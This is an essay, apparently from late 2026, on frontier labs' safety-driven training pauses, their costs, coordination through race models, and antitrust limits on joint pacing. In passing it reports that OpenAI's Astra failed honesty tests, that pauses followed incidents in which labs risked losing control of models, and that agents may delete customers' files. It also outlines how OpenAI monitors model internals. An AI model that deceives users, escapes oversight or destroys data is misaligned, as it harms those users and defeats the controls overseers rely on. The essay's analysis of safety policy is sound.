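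Starting a training run six weeks late may also delay the model's release by less than six weeks. For example, a lab might postpone a 12-week run by six weeks. During the wait, its researchers find a method that needs 10% less computing power, and a delivery of chips gives the lab 10% more. The run now takes just under 10 weeks, so it ends less than four weeks late. If the lab has also used the wait to build safeguards that would otherwise have taken two weeks after training, it can release the model less than two weeks late. Until the run starts, the lab can use the idle chips to improve the models it already sells.

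Amodei said he might also extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

Lifland estimated that the effect on AI progress as a whole is tiny. In his group's model, the delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. At 14 points a year, three days of progress is about a tenth of a point.

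The 14-day wait attracted less attention but has a larger effect in the same model, because it applies to every new frontier model, whereas the delay to pretraining happens once. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the wait would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

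The delay may set Anthropic back by more than the three days in Lifland's estimate. A company can lose a large customer because its model is a month late, even if AI as a whole advances just as fast. A lab that slows down alone may therefore lose a noticeable amount of business and gain very little time for the world. But Amodei mainly wanted to protect the next model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and Anthropic can do both even if nobody else slows down.

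Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying, because they don't have its training schedule. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another commenter thought the pause was unlikely to be mostly fake, because Anthropic would lose trust for a very small gain.

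The staff moves are better evidence that slowing down sets a lab back, since a researcher who spends the winter on security is not improving the next model. But the moves are small for a company of Anthropic's size. The LinkedIn estimate of how many employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* implies that Anthropic had a staff of about 5,400 in July, so 150 people would be less than 3% of the staff, though presumably a much larger share of the people who build models.

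OpenAI's monitoring may slow it down more than its two-week pause in August did. Detectors that use little computing power check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more. This adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed, so a lab with a fixed supply of chips can do about 17% less of the monitored work. The pause took up about 4% of a year, while the monitoring is ongoing. The monitoring covers only reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, and any use of Astra with tools, so it must take up less than about 17% of OpenAI's total computing power.

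Nearly all these figures come from the companies. OpenAI said its stricter security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead", but did not say how much. Both claims are plausible, but both companies benefit from being believed. Outsiders can check launch dates, cancelled products and share prices, which suggest a less dramatic effect.

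### What customers and investors did

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it was slowing the model's development. The company had not published a launch date, so nobody outside it can say how late the release was. The slowdown doesn't seem to have deterred customers, since heavy use of Astra soon left OpenAI short of computing power.

The second pause looks more expensive. OpenAI went without its planned flagship in October, and its revenue then stalled about 20% below its own expectations, a shortfall of roughly $1 billion a month.

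The missing launch may explain some of that shortfall, but GPT-6.2's poor reception and competition from Google may also have contributed. Launching GPT-6.1 Astra, which failed tests of honesty, could have driven away customers too, especially businesses that give agents access to their own systems.

Semafor argued that for AI companies "safety is the product", since OpenAI won't last long if what it builds is unreliable. This is a good reason to expect some pauses even from a lab that cares only about money, but it is less reassuring about dangers that customers don't notice. A business will quickly complain about an agent that deletes its files, but it has little reason to ask whether the same model might one day shape the goals of the model that replaces it. A lab that pauses to satisfy customers could therefore resume before solving the problems that worry safety researchers most.

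Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after Amodei announced the delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). At the share sale's $1.5 trillion valuation, a 7% rise would be worth about $105 billion. That figure doesn't measure the value of the pause itself, because the rise may reflect what investors believed about Anthropic's lead. Unconfirmed rumours had spread over the previous weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption, which may have made investors think its technology was further ahead. They may also have concluded that a company willing to wait six weeks was comfortable with its lead. Still, the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that a lab's share price always falls when it slows down.

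Anthropic's share sale supports the same conclusion. The company had disclosed its summer pauses by September 1, and investors still bought the shares in November. But *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the company announced the longer delay on November 30, 11 days after trading began. Announcing it before setting the share price would have been a harder test of how much money the company was prepared to risk.

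In September, OpenAI decided to delay its share sale, possibly because it expected to release models more slowly, or because it would have had to explain its heavy spending to new shareholders. Without an account from OpenAI or its bankers, the delay can't count as a cost of pausing.

Short pauses have therefore done labs little visible harm so far, with the possible exception of OpenAI's lost launch in October. They also came at a time when slowing down was fairly easy, because a lab loses little ground to a rival that has also stopped. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer, and OpenAI had only recently recovered from its second pause when Anthropic's delay began. Neither company has paused for six months while its competitors continued at full speed, so the 2026 record provides little evidence of how far that would set a lab back.

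### Why labs want their rivals to slow down too

Both labs say they would rather slow down together. In the two-lab example, an enforceable agreement to take every precaution raises each lab's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.5, and neither loses its chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggest that teams reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging into joint projects or agreeing on common aims. Trust would also make it easier for teams to agree to take more precautions than competition would otherwise allow.

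The summer pauses at both labs followed incidents involving their own models, which explains the pauses better than the shared statement *Pacing the Frontier* does, though the statement may have made them easier to justify inside each company. Some people in the industry thought the labs had already begun to coordinate through it. Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, asked on X whether the pauses were a "success story" for the statement, and hoped that next time the labs would act before losing control of anything.

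Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, was more pessimistic. He said it will take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" for people to stay in charge of their own civilisation, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

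The race model gives some support to Adler's emphasis on predictability. One lab's caution makes a rival more careful only if the rival knows about it in time to respond. Anthropic disclosed its summer pause after most of the training had resumed, so OpenAI could hardly have planned around it. A lab gives its rivals a much better reason to slow down too if it announces a pause in advance, says exactly what the pause covers and lets an outsider check it.

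However, evaluators who verify that a lab has stopped training may also learn how capable its models are, and in the paper such knowledge can make a race more dangerous. With two labs, a µ of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows anyone's capability, 56% if each lab knows only its own and 42% if both know both. The first case isn't realistic, since labs always know something about their own models. Sharing more information would then reduce the risk from 56% to 42%. At an enmity of 1, sharing would make no difference, because the risk is two-thirds in both cases. Evaluators could also confirm that a lab has stopped without passing its test scores to competitors.

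### The obstacle of competition law

Anthropic called in September for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". It included the word "lawful" because, in the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If the leading labs agreed to launch nothing new before March, they would be jointly limiting what customers can buy, much as a cartel does.

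A good motive might not protect labs from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had barred engineers from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering could endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. Labs that defended their agreement by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a rather similar argument.

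An agreement about training is harder to classify under antitrust law than one about launches, since no customer buys a training run. But companies compete by improving their products, so rivals that agree to improve more slowly are competing less. Their lawyers would probably want government approval before they made such an agreement.

Antitrust law guards against real harms here. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google slowed down together, their customers would wait longer for better models and might keep paying high prices for the old ones. The three companies could also use shared safety standards to burden smaller competitors. An exemption for pacing should therefore be narrow. It could let labs agree on a waiting period or on the safeguards a training run needs, while forbidding them to discuss prices or divide up customers.

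Labs already have some lawful options. Each can decide independently to pause, even if it hopes others will do the same. Rivals can generally petition the government together for stricter rules, and they can usually cooperate more easily on technical safety standards than on limits to what they sell. A lab can also inform officials instead of its competitors. In August, OpenAI voluntarily told the Trump administration that it planned to delay Astra, a White House official told Axios.

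Legislation would remove most of the legal risk, because companies that obey the same law have not conspired with one another. It would also bind labs that refuse to join a voluntary agreement. An American law would not bind Chinese developers, though, which is partly why OpenAI wants an international body that could slow AI development, as The Decoder reported. Setting one up would take much longer than six weeks. Until then, a lab that wants others to slow down too can announce its own pause early and let outsiders verify it, both without a competitor's agreement.
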